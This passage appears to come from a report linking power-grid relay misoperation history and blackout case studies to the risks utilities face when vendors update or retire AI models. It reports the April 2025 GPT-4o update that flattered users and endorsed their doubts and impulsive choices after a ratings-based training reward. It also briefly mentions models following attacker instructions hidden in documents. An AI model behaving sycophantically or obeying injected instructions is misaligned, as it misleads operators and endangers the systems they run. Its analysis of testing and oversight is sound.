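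Coordination, the subject of PRC-027-1, accounted for 11 of the 104 cases. Some errors that WECC lists under other headings may also have been coordination problems, but many clearly were not. The largest identified group, with 22 cases, involved differential protection, which compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. A transformer draws a brief surge of current when it is switched on, and a differential relay with the wrong threshold can respond to this surge as if it were a fault. Sending the settings to a neighbouring company would probably not reveal such an error, but a realistic test of the relay might.

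WECC therefore recommends testing as well as better paperwork. Where relays at both ends of a line communicate, it suggests feeding simulated fault signals to both ends at once, synchronized by satellite clocks. It also recommends standard settings templates, peer review, and comparing the settings a technician found in the relay with those left there afterwards. A utility installing an AI model would have similar reasons to test the complete application, with its real documents and tools attached, rather than rely on the vendor's test results.

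WECC also advises owners to record the version of the firmware (the manufacturer's software) in each relay. If they test a relay in the laboratory with a simulated grid, they should use the firmware version installed in the field, because otherwise the results may not be valid. So relay engineers already treat a test result as evidence about one version of the vendor's software.

All 104 misoperations involved digital relays. Almost every new installation uses them, and errors are more likely in new installations, so WECC doesn't take this as evidence that digital relays are worse. Settings errors rose from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024. WECC suggests that new relays with unfamiliar configuration methods and the retirement of experienced engineers may explain the rise, but it didn't test either explanation. The count then fell to 70 in 2025, so some of the rise may have been chance.

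### How much of the improvement is due to change control

Misoperation rates have fallen in several regions, but the data can't show whether this is because power companies change their settings carefully. Every owner of relays on the Bulk Electric System works under the same rules, so there is no comparison group that changes its settings without review. Many relays on local lines fall outside those rules, but their owners don't report misoperations to NERC, and local networks differ from the main grid in other ways too.

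A comparison over time doesn't help much either. The western grid had 62 misoperations from incorrect settings in 2020, the last full year before PRC-027-1 took effect, and more in every later year except 2023. This doesn't mean the standard failed, because many companies already had their own review procedures, most relays in service still had settings from before 2021, and the first six-year round of periodic studies has not yet ended.

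Results look more encouraging in the ReliabilityFirst region, where Teafatiller reports that the rate was above 11% from 2016 to 2019 and had fallen to 8.62% by 2021. But ReliabilityFirst describes several other changes in the same period: quarterly reviews in which engineers from different companies examined each other's misoperations, outreach to power plant owners as well as transmission companies, and the replacement of old protection designs. Bernhagen lists a similar mix of efforts by MRO in 2025, with a data clean-up, a workshop, and individual meetings with the companies responsible for about 80% of the region's misoperations. WECC credits a decade of decline in the West to its joint work with industry. Any of these measures may have helped, but the annual rate can't separate their effects.

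The statistics also don't separate settings that were properly reviewed from those that weren't. In *AEP, Springdale to Pay $180K in NERC Penalties*, Mann (2026) reported that FERC had approved settlements with two utilities for breaking standards on relay settings. If one of their relays had tripped wrongly, the trip would have been counted in the same category as one caused by an error that a careful reviewer missed.

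The reports themselves have problems. Owners often don't correct the cause they gave for a misoperation when ReliabilityFirst asks them to, and some forget to update the report after they find the real cause. In the northeastern region, NERC traced part of the increase in 2024 to one company that had changed its reporting criteria. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, the standard that requires owners to find and fix the causes of misoperations, does not cover remedial action schemes.

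Better data may come from a NERC working group. According to Ndusorouwa (2026), in *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*, the group planned to publish its first detailed analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026, concentrating on incorrect settings and relay failures. It also wants owners to fill in more of the reporting form, but the new version may not arrive until 2028. The group has started a short paper on AI in protection systems and has discussed an EPRI tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. If utilities start using such tools, it would make sense to record on the new form whether an AI model proposed the setting and, if so, which version of the model.

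Despite these gaps, the records are good evidence that some settings errors will get through review, since settings remain a leading cause of misoperations after years of mandatory review. Protection engineers find many of these errors only because they investigate each misoperation. A utility that thoroughly reviewed every new AI model version would still need a way to notice bad advice once the model was in service. That is harder, because bad advice doesn't open a circuit breaker and prompt an investigation.

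### The Southwest blackout of 2011

Misoperation counts also leave out cases where every device followed its settings but nobody had studied the combined effect. These cases can be much more serious than a single wrong trip. NERC once told the industry that protection systems had contributed to every major disturbance since 1965, according to The Electricity Forum's *NERC launches initiative to address outages*.

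On 8 September 2011, a technician at a substation in Arizona missed a step while taking equipment out of service, and a 500-kilovolt line that carried power towards San Diego tripped. The grid should have survived the loss of one line, but 11 minutes later San Diego had lost power, along with parts of Arizona, the rest of southern California and Baja California in Mexico. The blackout affected about 2.7 million customers, some for up to 12 hours. FERC and NERC investigated jointly and published *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* the following year.

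When the line tripped, its power moved to other routes, including the smaller network of the Imperial Irrigation District. Two transformers there overloaded, and their relays disconnected them within 40 seconds. The district had set these relays to trip at 127% of the transformers' normal rating, while the emergency rating, which the transformers could carry for a limited time, was 110%. The narrow gap between the emergency rating and the trip setting left operators almost no time to reduce the load before the relays acted.

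More equipment tripped over the next ten minutes, and San Diego drew more and more of its power through the lines at the San Onofre nuclear plant. When the total current on those lines exceeded 8,000 amperes, the limit set in an automatic scheme at the plant, the scheme opened the lines and separated San Diego from the grid to the north. The area it cut off didn't have enough generation of its own and collapsed.

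The scheme worked as designed, but the investigators found that none of the companies involved, including its owner, Southern California Edison, had studied how its operation would affect the wider grid. Companies had also left much of their neighbours' equipment and many lower-voltage lines out of their studies. The investigators recommended that owners study all such schemes and leave operators more time between an emergency rating and an automatic trip. PRC-012-2 later required outside review and regular re-evaluation of remedial action schemes.

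The utilities owned the relevant settings in this case and could have added the scheme to their computer models at any time, because its trigger was a single known number.

### The South Australian blackout of 2016

On 28 September 2016, a storm with tornadoes brought down transmission towers north of Adelaide, South Australia. The damaged lines caused six voltage dips within about two minutes. Nine wind farms then cut their output by a total of 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds because of a protection setting that the grid operator didn't know existed.

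Replacement power immediately began to flow in from the neighbouring state of Victoria. Less than a second later, the main line between the two states was so overloaded that its protection disconnected it. South Australia had lost too much supply at once, and the whole state, about 850,000 customers, lost power.

*Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), 2017) explains why some wind farms lost output. Wind turbines must "ride through" short voltage dips, which means staying connected and resuming normal output afterwards. The turbines rode through the first dips, but their control software also counted them. If the count exceeded a limit within a set period, typically two minutes, the software reduced the turbine's output or disconnected it to protect the machine. The limit differed between wind farms, and those with higher limits kept running.

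AEMO had not known about the counter, which was missing from both the information it had received about the wind farms and the computer models it used to study the grid. A study of six dips with those models would have predicted that the turbines would stay connected. AEMO's later simulations indicated that if the turbines had stayed connected, the state would have kept its link to Victoria and avoided the blackout.

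Wind farm owners and turbine manufacturers quickly raised the limits, and AEMO concluded that the same number of dips would not cause the same loss again. Australia later added a specific requirement for repeated disturbances to its rules for new generators. In December 2020 a federal court ordered the owner of one wind farm, Snowtown 2, to pay A$1 million for using protection settings that AEMO and the local transmission company had not approved.

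A year of good operation would not have exposed this limit. Single voltage dips are common, and the turbines handled each one correctly. Those successes made the wind farms look more reliable but did not test how the turbines would respond to several dips close together. An AI model's operating record has the same gap if every emergency during the trial year was short and simple.

### The Blue Cut fire

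On 16 August 2016, six weeks before the South Australian blackout, a wildfire burned beneath a group of major transmission lines east of Los Angeles. Smoke and heat caused a series of faults. The most important one occurred at 11:45 a.m., and relays cleared it in about 0.04 seconds, which was normal. At almost the same moment, solar plants across southern California lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of output, although none of them had been cut off from the grid.

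NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traced the loss of about 1,200 megawatts of solar power to inverters, the devices that convert a solar plant's direct current into alternating current. About 700 of those megawatts were lost because inverters miscalculated the grid's frequency. The fault briefly distorted the voltage wave, which led the inverters' software to calculate a frequency below 57 hertz. The actual frequency, normally 60 hertz, never fell below about 59.87. The inverters were set to disconnect without delay below 57 hertz, so a false reading lasting a fraction of a second was enough to disconnect them.

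Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that stopped producing current when voltage fell below about 90% of normal and then took time to recover. Many plant owners and grid planners hadn't known that inverters on the transmission system did this, and the planners' models didn't include it.

No customers lost power this time. The inverter manufacturer recommended adding a delay before a low-frequency trip, so that a momentary false reading would no longer cause one, and NERC issued an alert to the industry. The fix worked when another fire caused faults in the same area in October 2017, and NERC found no repeat of the false frequency trips. But the faults still caused the grid to lose roughly 900 megawatts of solar power. Some inverters again stopped at low voltage, and others tripped on very brief spikes of high voltage, which nobody had identified as a problem the year before.

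### Limits in other companies' software

In both South Australia and California, equipment makers had written the software that contained the limit, and grid operators studied models that left it out. More studies using those models would have given the same wrong answer. The operators needed the manufacturers to disclose how the equipment behaved, and they then needed to check that description against recordings of real faults.

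Regulators have been slow to require this. In its order on solar, wind and battery plants, FERC told NERC to write standards on data sharing, model validation, planning studies and performance. The standards on data sharing and model validation were due by 4 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2026), more than nine years after the Blue Cut fire. PRC-024-4 replaced the previous version of the standard for generators' protection settings on 1 October 2026, the date announced in Texas RE's *Main Articles* (2026). Texas RE reports that solar and wind plants in Texas still sometimes fail to ride through low voltage, although the number and size of these events are falling.

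A similar problem has appeared among the grid's customers. In Virginia, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load disconnected after a device failed on a 230-kilovolt line, according to Texas RE. NERC found that the line's automatic attempts to reconnect had produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Backup power systems in many data centres count dips, much as the Australian turbines did, and switch to their own supply after about three in a minute. In 2025, data centres reduced their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts in each of two further cases, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of NERC's latest annual report.

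An AI service that runs on a vendor's computers can have hidden limits of this kind. For example, the vendor may cap the number of requests a customer can send per minute, or move requests to a smaller model when demand is high. A control room might stay well below the cap for a year and then exceed it during a major storm, when thousands of alarms arrive and many other utilities are using the same service. The utility could ask the vendor to list such limits in the contract, and could also test the application at storm volumes before relying on it.

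## How often vendors change or withdraw AI models

A utility that uses an outside vendor's model has to follow the vendor's release dates, which determine how often a newer version is available, and its retirement dates, which determine when the utility has to move to one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, now release new versions every few weeks. The time a version stays available varies much more, from less than two months to well over a year.

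### Fixed names and moving names

OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved the alias to a new version on 24 November 2026 and will keep updating it regularly. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models instead for software that people depend on.

Google also changes which models its aliases point to, and sometimes points them to previews, which are versions offered for trial before general release. On 21 January 2026 it pointed gemini-flash-latest to a preview, and on 19 May it moved the alias to a generally available model. Applications that used the alias therefore ran on a preview for about four months.

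Even a date in a model's name does not guarantee a fixed version. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the previous preview's name, which ended in "03-25", to the new weights. Applications that still used the March name were therefore switched to the May version, and a log of the model names they requested would not have shown the change.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 two identifiers, one with a date and one without, and will retire both on the same day. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have an identifier without a date, but each version still has its own identifier.

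### Notice before retirement

OpenAI commits to at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months' notice, although neither model looks like a specialised variant.

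When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires the versions that customers have trained further on their own data. A utility that had trained GPT-4.1 on its outage records would lose that version along with the original in January 2027. It might not be able to repeat the training on a successor, because OpenAI is closing its self-service training to new jobs the same month. OpenAI also scheduled its hosted model-testing tools to shut down on 30 November 2026, so a utility that kept its acceptance tests there would need to move them before then.

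Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Its *Model deprecations* also lists an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release, which makes the short notice easier to plan around. But Anthropic emails only customers who use a model directly through its own service. If a software firm has built the model into a control-room product, the email goes to that firm. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude models, and on some of their platforms they set their own retirement dates.

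Anthropic has committed to long-term preservation of its old models' weights and hopes to make the models publicly available again. Neither OpenAI nor Google makes a similar promise in its retirement rules. For now, customers can't run Anthropic's retired models either, so a utility investigating bad advice from a retired version couldn't ask it the same question again.

Google's rules have changed more often. In March 2026 Google Cloud's *Model versions* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a retirement date of 17 June 2026. By May Google Cloud had moved the date to no earlier than 16 October and stopped setting retirement dates at release. It would instead announce them once the next stable version was out. On 18 September Google told users of its separate developer service that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available "until further notice". It gave that notice 45 days later. According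 to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December.

For a tool that advises operators, a failed request is probably safer than a rerouted one. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so the application's owner finds out immediately. If Google reroutes the requests instead, the application may keep working with answers from a model that the utility never tested.

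How long a model stays available can also depend on where the utility buys it. Google's developer service stopped serving Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed it as a supported model on 16 November.

Vendors also withdraw settings that users rely on to control a model. Anthropic has removed "temperature", which sets how randomly the model chooses each word, from the latest version of its programming interface. Google deprecated the same setting in July 2026. A utility that had set temperature low to get more repeatable answers would need to find another way to get them and test again.

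### How long versions last

The table gives service lives for eleven models from 2025 and 2026. For most of Google's models, service ends when Google starts sending requests to a different model. A notice of zero means Google announced the change in its changelog on the day it took effect. Dates from 11 December 2026 onwards are planned.

| Version | Vendor | Released | Withdrawn or rerouted | Days in service | Days of notice |
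|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 640 | 92 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 604 | 183 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 532 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 | 504 | 182 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 491 | 183 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 481 | 103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 | 61 |
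| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 142 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 63 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 56 | 0 |

The three models with the shortest service lives are all Google models from 2026. This doesn't prove that service lives are getting shorter in general, because the table includes a 2026 model only if its vendor has already set an end date. Anthropic's generally available models from 2026 are all still in service, and the company won't retire any of them before February 2027.

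Even the longer model lifetimes are short for a utility that wants an operating record before it grants a model any authority. If the utility had started a one-year trial of Claude Opus 4.1 on the day of release, Anthropic would have withdrawn the model on the day the trial ended. The same trial of GPT-5 would have ended in August 2026, about four months before OpenAI shut the model down. If the utility had then submitted GPT-5 for a review with the four full calendar months allowed for a RAS, the shutdown would have come before the review was due to finish.

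### A new model every few weeks

Vendors release models much faster than they retire them. When Gemini 4 Neon came out in November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, noted that Google's releases were still speeding up. Neon was the last of four Gemini 4 models that Google made generally available between 13 October and 18 November. A coordinator that received the first model for a RAS-style review on 13 October could take until the end of February to finish. By then the other three would have been out for more than three months, and Google would have been redirecting requests for the first model to one of its successors since mid-December.

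Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) found a similar pace in Google's cheaper, faster models over the summer. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google's chief executive had said would arrive in June, had not been released by early September. A utility that had planned its next round of tests around that model could not yet have run them.

Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, roughly one every two months. But it keeps each version available for at least a year, so a utility that changed models only when forced to could skip most of them and review about one a year. With OpenAI's general models, the utility could wait somewhat longer between reviews. It would often be using a less capable model than the newest one, but it could do each review properly.

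### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

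The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It didn't announce the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

Users noticed quickly. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The bad version was in full use for about four days. Users had no way to reverse the change themselves and depended on OpenAI, which still had the old weights.

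In a control room, a model like this might agree with an operator's mistaken diagnosis of a fault. An ordinary accuracy test could miss the problem, because neutral questions don't contain an opinion for the model to agree with. A utility would need test questions in which the operator confidently states a wrong diagnosis.

Applications that used a dated version of GPT-4o kept the same model weights. OpenAI also offered developers an alias that followed the ChatGPT version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* covered the alias's retirement. Two of the dated versions will remain available until January 2027.

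### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three overlapping faults in the software and servers that ran its models. The faults made some answers worse even though the models' weights did not change.

The longest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

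On 25 August Anthropic introduced two more faults. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally made a model insert Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious errors into computer code. The other was a change to how the software selects each word. It exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and as a result the software sometimes excluded the most likely word from its choices.

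Anthropic learned of the problem mainly from users. Complaints began in early August but at first looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's own tests did not reveal the decline, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports hard to reconcile. Anthropic reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September and the word-selection change between 4 and 12 September. It began correcting the routing on 4 September and finished on its own service by 16 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

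A utility's record of model versions would have shown nothing unusual throughout. Daily testing would have helped, but only with enough questions. Suppose a utility sent 100 test questions a day while 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers. If each question had that same chance independently, the probability that none were misrouted on a given day would be 0.992^100, or about 45%. Some misrouted questions would still have received good answers, so the fault could easily have gone unnoticed for days.

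### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported that the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June 2026. They were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public. The Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after 19 days.

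The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, although the models became unavailable to Americans too. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributed the action to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes criticism that the action was arbitrary and came after the fact.

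This time the models were gone, so users did not have to detect a subtle change in quality. Anthropic's 60 days' notice did not protect customers, and they could do nothing to reverse the decision. But the action covered only two models, so a utility that had also tested an older Claude version could have gone back to it while it waited.

Utilities outside the United States have more reason to worry about this kind of withdrawal. NERC's standards also apply in much of Canada, and Britain's system operator is developing AI for dispatch with a Google project. An American export decision could take a model away from Canadian utilities or the British operator on very short notice, or delay a replacement they were counting on. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

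### Paying a vendor to keep a version

OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity, which would let them keep using a model after its general shutdown date. A utility could use this to finish a long trial, or to keep an approved version in service while it reviews the next one. OpenAI doesn't publish a price or a maximum period, so the utility would have to negotiate both.

An agreement to keep the same weights would have protected a customer from the GPT-4o update. It would not have prevented Anthropic's serving faults, unless it also required the vendor to test its serving software and report any changes. It could not have overridden the export order either. The vendor might also need to change a model quickly if someone found a way to make it reveal confidential data, so a utility should hesitate to sign a contract that forbids such a change.

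### Running an open-weight model

A utility can avoid the vendor's retirement date by running an open-weight model, one with published weights, on its own machines, as GridCompanion's developers did. A local copy would keep working through a withdrawal like the one in June 2026.

Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company does not give the same protection. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, gives customers 14 days' notice before it retires a model. The weights may still be available elsewhere, but the utility would have two weeks to find another host or buy hardware and then repeat its tests.

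Running a large model takes substantial hardware. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from late 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Simon Willison, a software developer, reported on a test that ran a 658-gigabyte version on two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The computers produced about 15 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that speed, the test's answer of roughly 3,500 tokens took nearly four minutes, which is too slow for an operator in an emergency. Faster equipment exists but costs more. Control room staff would also want a spare set in case the first one failed, and probably another for testing changes.

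A smaller model needs much less equipment but may fall behind sooner. Google released the open-weight Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma 4 in April 2026. On Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scores 10 and the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scores 39. A utility that had kept Gemma 3 for stability would have missed most of that improvement after about a year. The gap might matter little for a narrow task such as sorting alarms, but it could matter a lot for investigating an unfamiliar disturbance. The utility would need to compare the models on its own cases to find out.

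Security is harder still, because the program that runs the model needs patches like any other software, and each patch can slightly change the model's answers. The model itself can also have weaknesses. For example, it might follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. The original developer may fix such a weakness only in the next version. The utility would then have to add its own safeguards around the old model, retrain it, or move to the new version after all.

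The utility also takes on the support work that a vendor would otherwise do. If a processor fails after four years, its manufacturer may no longer sell the same type. The replacement may do the arithmetic in a slightly different order, and the resulting small rounding differences can sometimes lead the model to choose a different word. The utility would need to rerun its tests before treating the new processor as an in-kind replacement.

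## What experiments find when one model version replaces another

When a vendor withdraws a model, the utility needs to know whether the replacement does the same job at least as well. Vendors publish average scores, but an average can rise even when the replacement does worse on cases the utility depends on.

Suppose a utility has 1,000 logged outage requests with known correct answers. The old version gets 940 right (94%) and the new one gets 960 (96%). The new version corrects 40 of the old version's 60 mistakes, but it also makes mistakes on 20 requests (2% of the total) that the old version handled correctly. Researchers call each of these 20 new mistakes a negative flip.

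The utility could not work out the 2% from the two scores alone and would have to compare the versions case by case. With the same scores, the new version might have corrected 20 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected all 60 and made 40 new ones, so the negative flip rate could be anything from 0 to 4%. Some researchers count only the cases that the old version got right, which gives 20 out of 940, or 2.1%. The two definitions give similar rates here, but the rates differ much more when the old version is often wrong.

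### Experiments before 2024

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how updates affect people who work with an AI adviser. Online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects were defective. For each object, a player could accept the adviser's answer or work out the answer for no reward. Accepting earned 4 cents if the adviser was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The adviser was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even. To earn money, players had to learn which kinds of objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

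Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. If the more accurate adviser did make new errors, they did worse than they would have with the old one, because they had to relearn when to trust it. An operator who has used one model for a year has likewise learned when to trust it. But real operators also know the grid, whereas the players had no expertise of their own.

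*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers. It compared two networks with the same design and training images but different random starting values. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would give worse results on about 5% of the images. So a vendor could produce negative flips just by retraining a model, even with no intended changes.

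In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the best-known study of changes between language model versions, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the study's first edition, they asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

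But all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version said nearly every number was prime, and the June version said nearly every number was not. Neither version carried out the calculation. On this reading, the update had changed the model's usual answer, and there was no evidence that the model had lost any ability.

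Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 other numbers. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, about the level of random guessing. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. It may have done better here than in the critics' test because many of the new numbers were easy to rule out as primes, whereas the critics had left out every number with a factor below 30.

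The critics had a good point about ability, but a company's software that relied on the old behavior would still have given wrong answers until somebody found an instruction that worked on the new version.

### Upgrades of language models

The recent experiments described here measure how much an application can change when its developers replace only the model. None of them used outage requests, alarms or other power-system tasks, so their flip rates are not estimates for a control room.

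Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. A model that searches a library of operating procedures has to make similar judgments. The researchers ran the same prompts on successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. One prompt asked directly for a grade, and the other used a rubric, a list of questions that a good passage should answer.

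In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small open-weight models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. He counted performance on a question as worse only if the share of correct answers fell by more than random variation would explain.

| Upgrade | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Cases that got worse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Grading, direct prompt | 56% and 60% | 36% and 39% | 28.0% | Yu and colleagues |
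| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Grading, rubric | 39% and 50% | 45% and 51% | 11.5% | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | Grading, direct prompt | 47% and 59% | 54% and 62% | 5.7% | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | Grading, direct prompt | 45% and 52% | 47% and 51% | 2.3% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple choice | 37.0% | 38.6% | 10.3% | Cacioli |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Multiple choice | 44.9% | 47.7% | 12.7% | Cacioli |

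The grading rows give accuracy for two separate sets of queries and one flip rate for both combined. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all cases. Accuracy fell by about 20 points, so at least that percentage of all cases must have gone from right to wrong. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. Some of these errors are minor, because a grade of 2 counts as wrong if the human assessor gave a 3.

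With the rubric, the same upgrade improved accuracy. A utility could not tell from the vendor's announcement alone which result its own prompt would produce.

Going back to an old version can be as disruptive as upgrading. When Yu and colleagues moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with the direct prompt, 6.7% of cases got worse. Moving back made 21.8% worse, because the newer model was right much more often. A utility that rolled back a successful upgrade after several months would lose many correct answers that operators had come to expect.

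In Cacioli's test of Llama, the average gain was small, but the new version did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in law, economics and psychology but got worse in physics. For Qwen, chance could explain the number of questions on which the new version did worse. These models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may change less between versions.

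Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that could predict which answers an upgrade would make worse. They studied five upgrades of small open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The possible signs included the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same text. None worked reliably across tasks and upgrades.

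Confidence looked useful on multiple-choice questions only when the researchers limited the analysis to those the old version had answered correctly. On one set, it ranked a negative flip as riskier than another case 82% to 85% of the time. When they included all the questions, this fell to between 59% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The lower figures would apply to a control room, since nobody knows in advance whether the old version would have been right.

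### Agents that inherit unfinished work

When a model works as an agent, the program that runs it can affect the result of an upgrade. *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on 500 software repair tasks. With the program mini-SWE-agent, the success rate fell from 76.8% with the older model to 75.6% with the newer one, a difference of six tasks that could easily be chance. With Live-SWE-agent, it fell from 78.0% to 71.2%, a difference of 34 tasks, which is large enough to cause concern.

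A new version may also have to continue work that another model began, such as a half-finished outage review. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured how performance changes when one model takes over a conversation from another. The success rate fell by about 6 percentage points when Gemini-3 took over from GPT-5-mini, and by 7 or 8 when Claude Haiku took over from GPT-5-nano. The study recommends replaying old conversations through the new model before an upgrade and recording which model wrote each turn.

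In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a weaker model generally did better when it inherited a stronger model's work history. The changes were consistent with the replacement picking up its predecessor's habits, but the experiment did not prove that this was the cause. If habits pass on this way, a new version tested with an empty history may behave differently once it has a year of its predecessor's notes.

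The format of an agent's notes seems to affect how well they transfer to a new model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compared four ways of storing an agent's memory. Records with fixed fields transferred reliably. With compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 percentage points depending on the direction of the switch, according to a summary in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and Ray advise keeping the original records so that a later model can rebuild the notes, which would be impossible for a utility that stored only one model's summaries of past outages.

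### Moving prompts to a new model

Companies often spend weeks tuning a prompt to one model, and much of that work may not carry over to another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for each of 11 models on the other models, using 400 questions. The borrowed prompts generally brought no benefit, and on average they lowered accuracy by 1.4% compared with the receiving model's usual results.

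*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a system that assists contact centre staff and handles about 5.3 million chats a month. Its developers have had to change models roughly every 12 months because vendors withdraw the old ones. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first such change at the software company Tursio took a couple of months. The company then adopted a fixed procedure in which it runs a set of tests on the new version, rewrites the prompts that fail, repeats until every test passes, and checks the current workload. This cut the time to a couple of weeks, which would fit within most of the vendors' notice periods.

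Rewriting a prompt can also cause negative flips. *The Regression Tax* (2026) tested agents with and without packaged instructions for particular kinds of task, leaving the model unchanged. Across 18 combinations, the instructions produced 553 gains and 324 losses, and in every combination at least two tasks that had worked before failed. After repairing a prompt, a utility should therefore rerun all its tests, not just the ones that failed.

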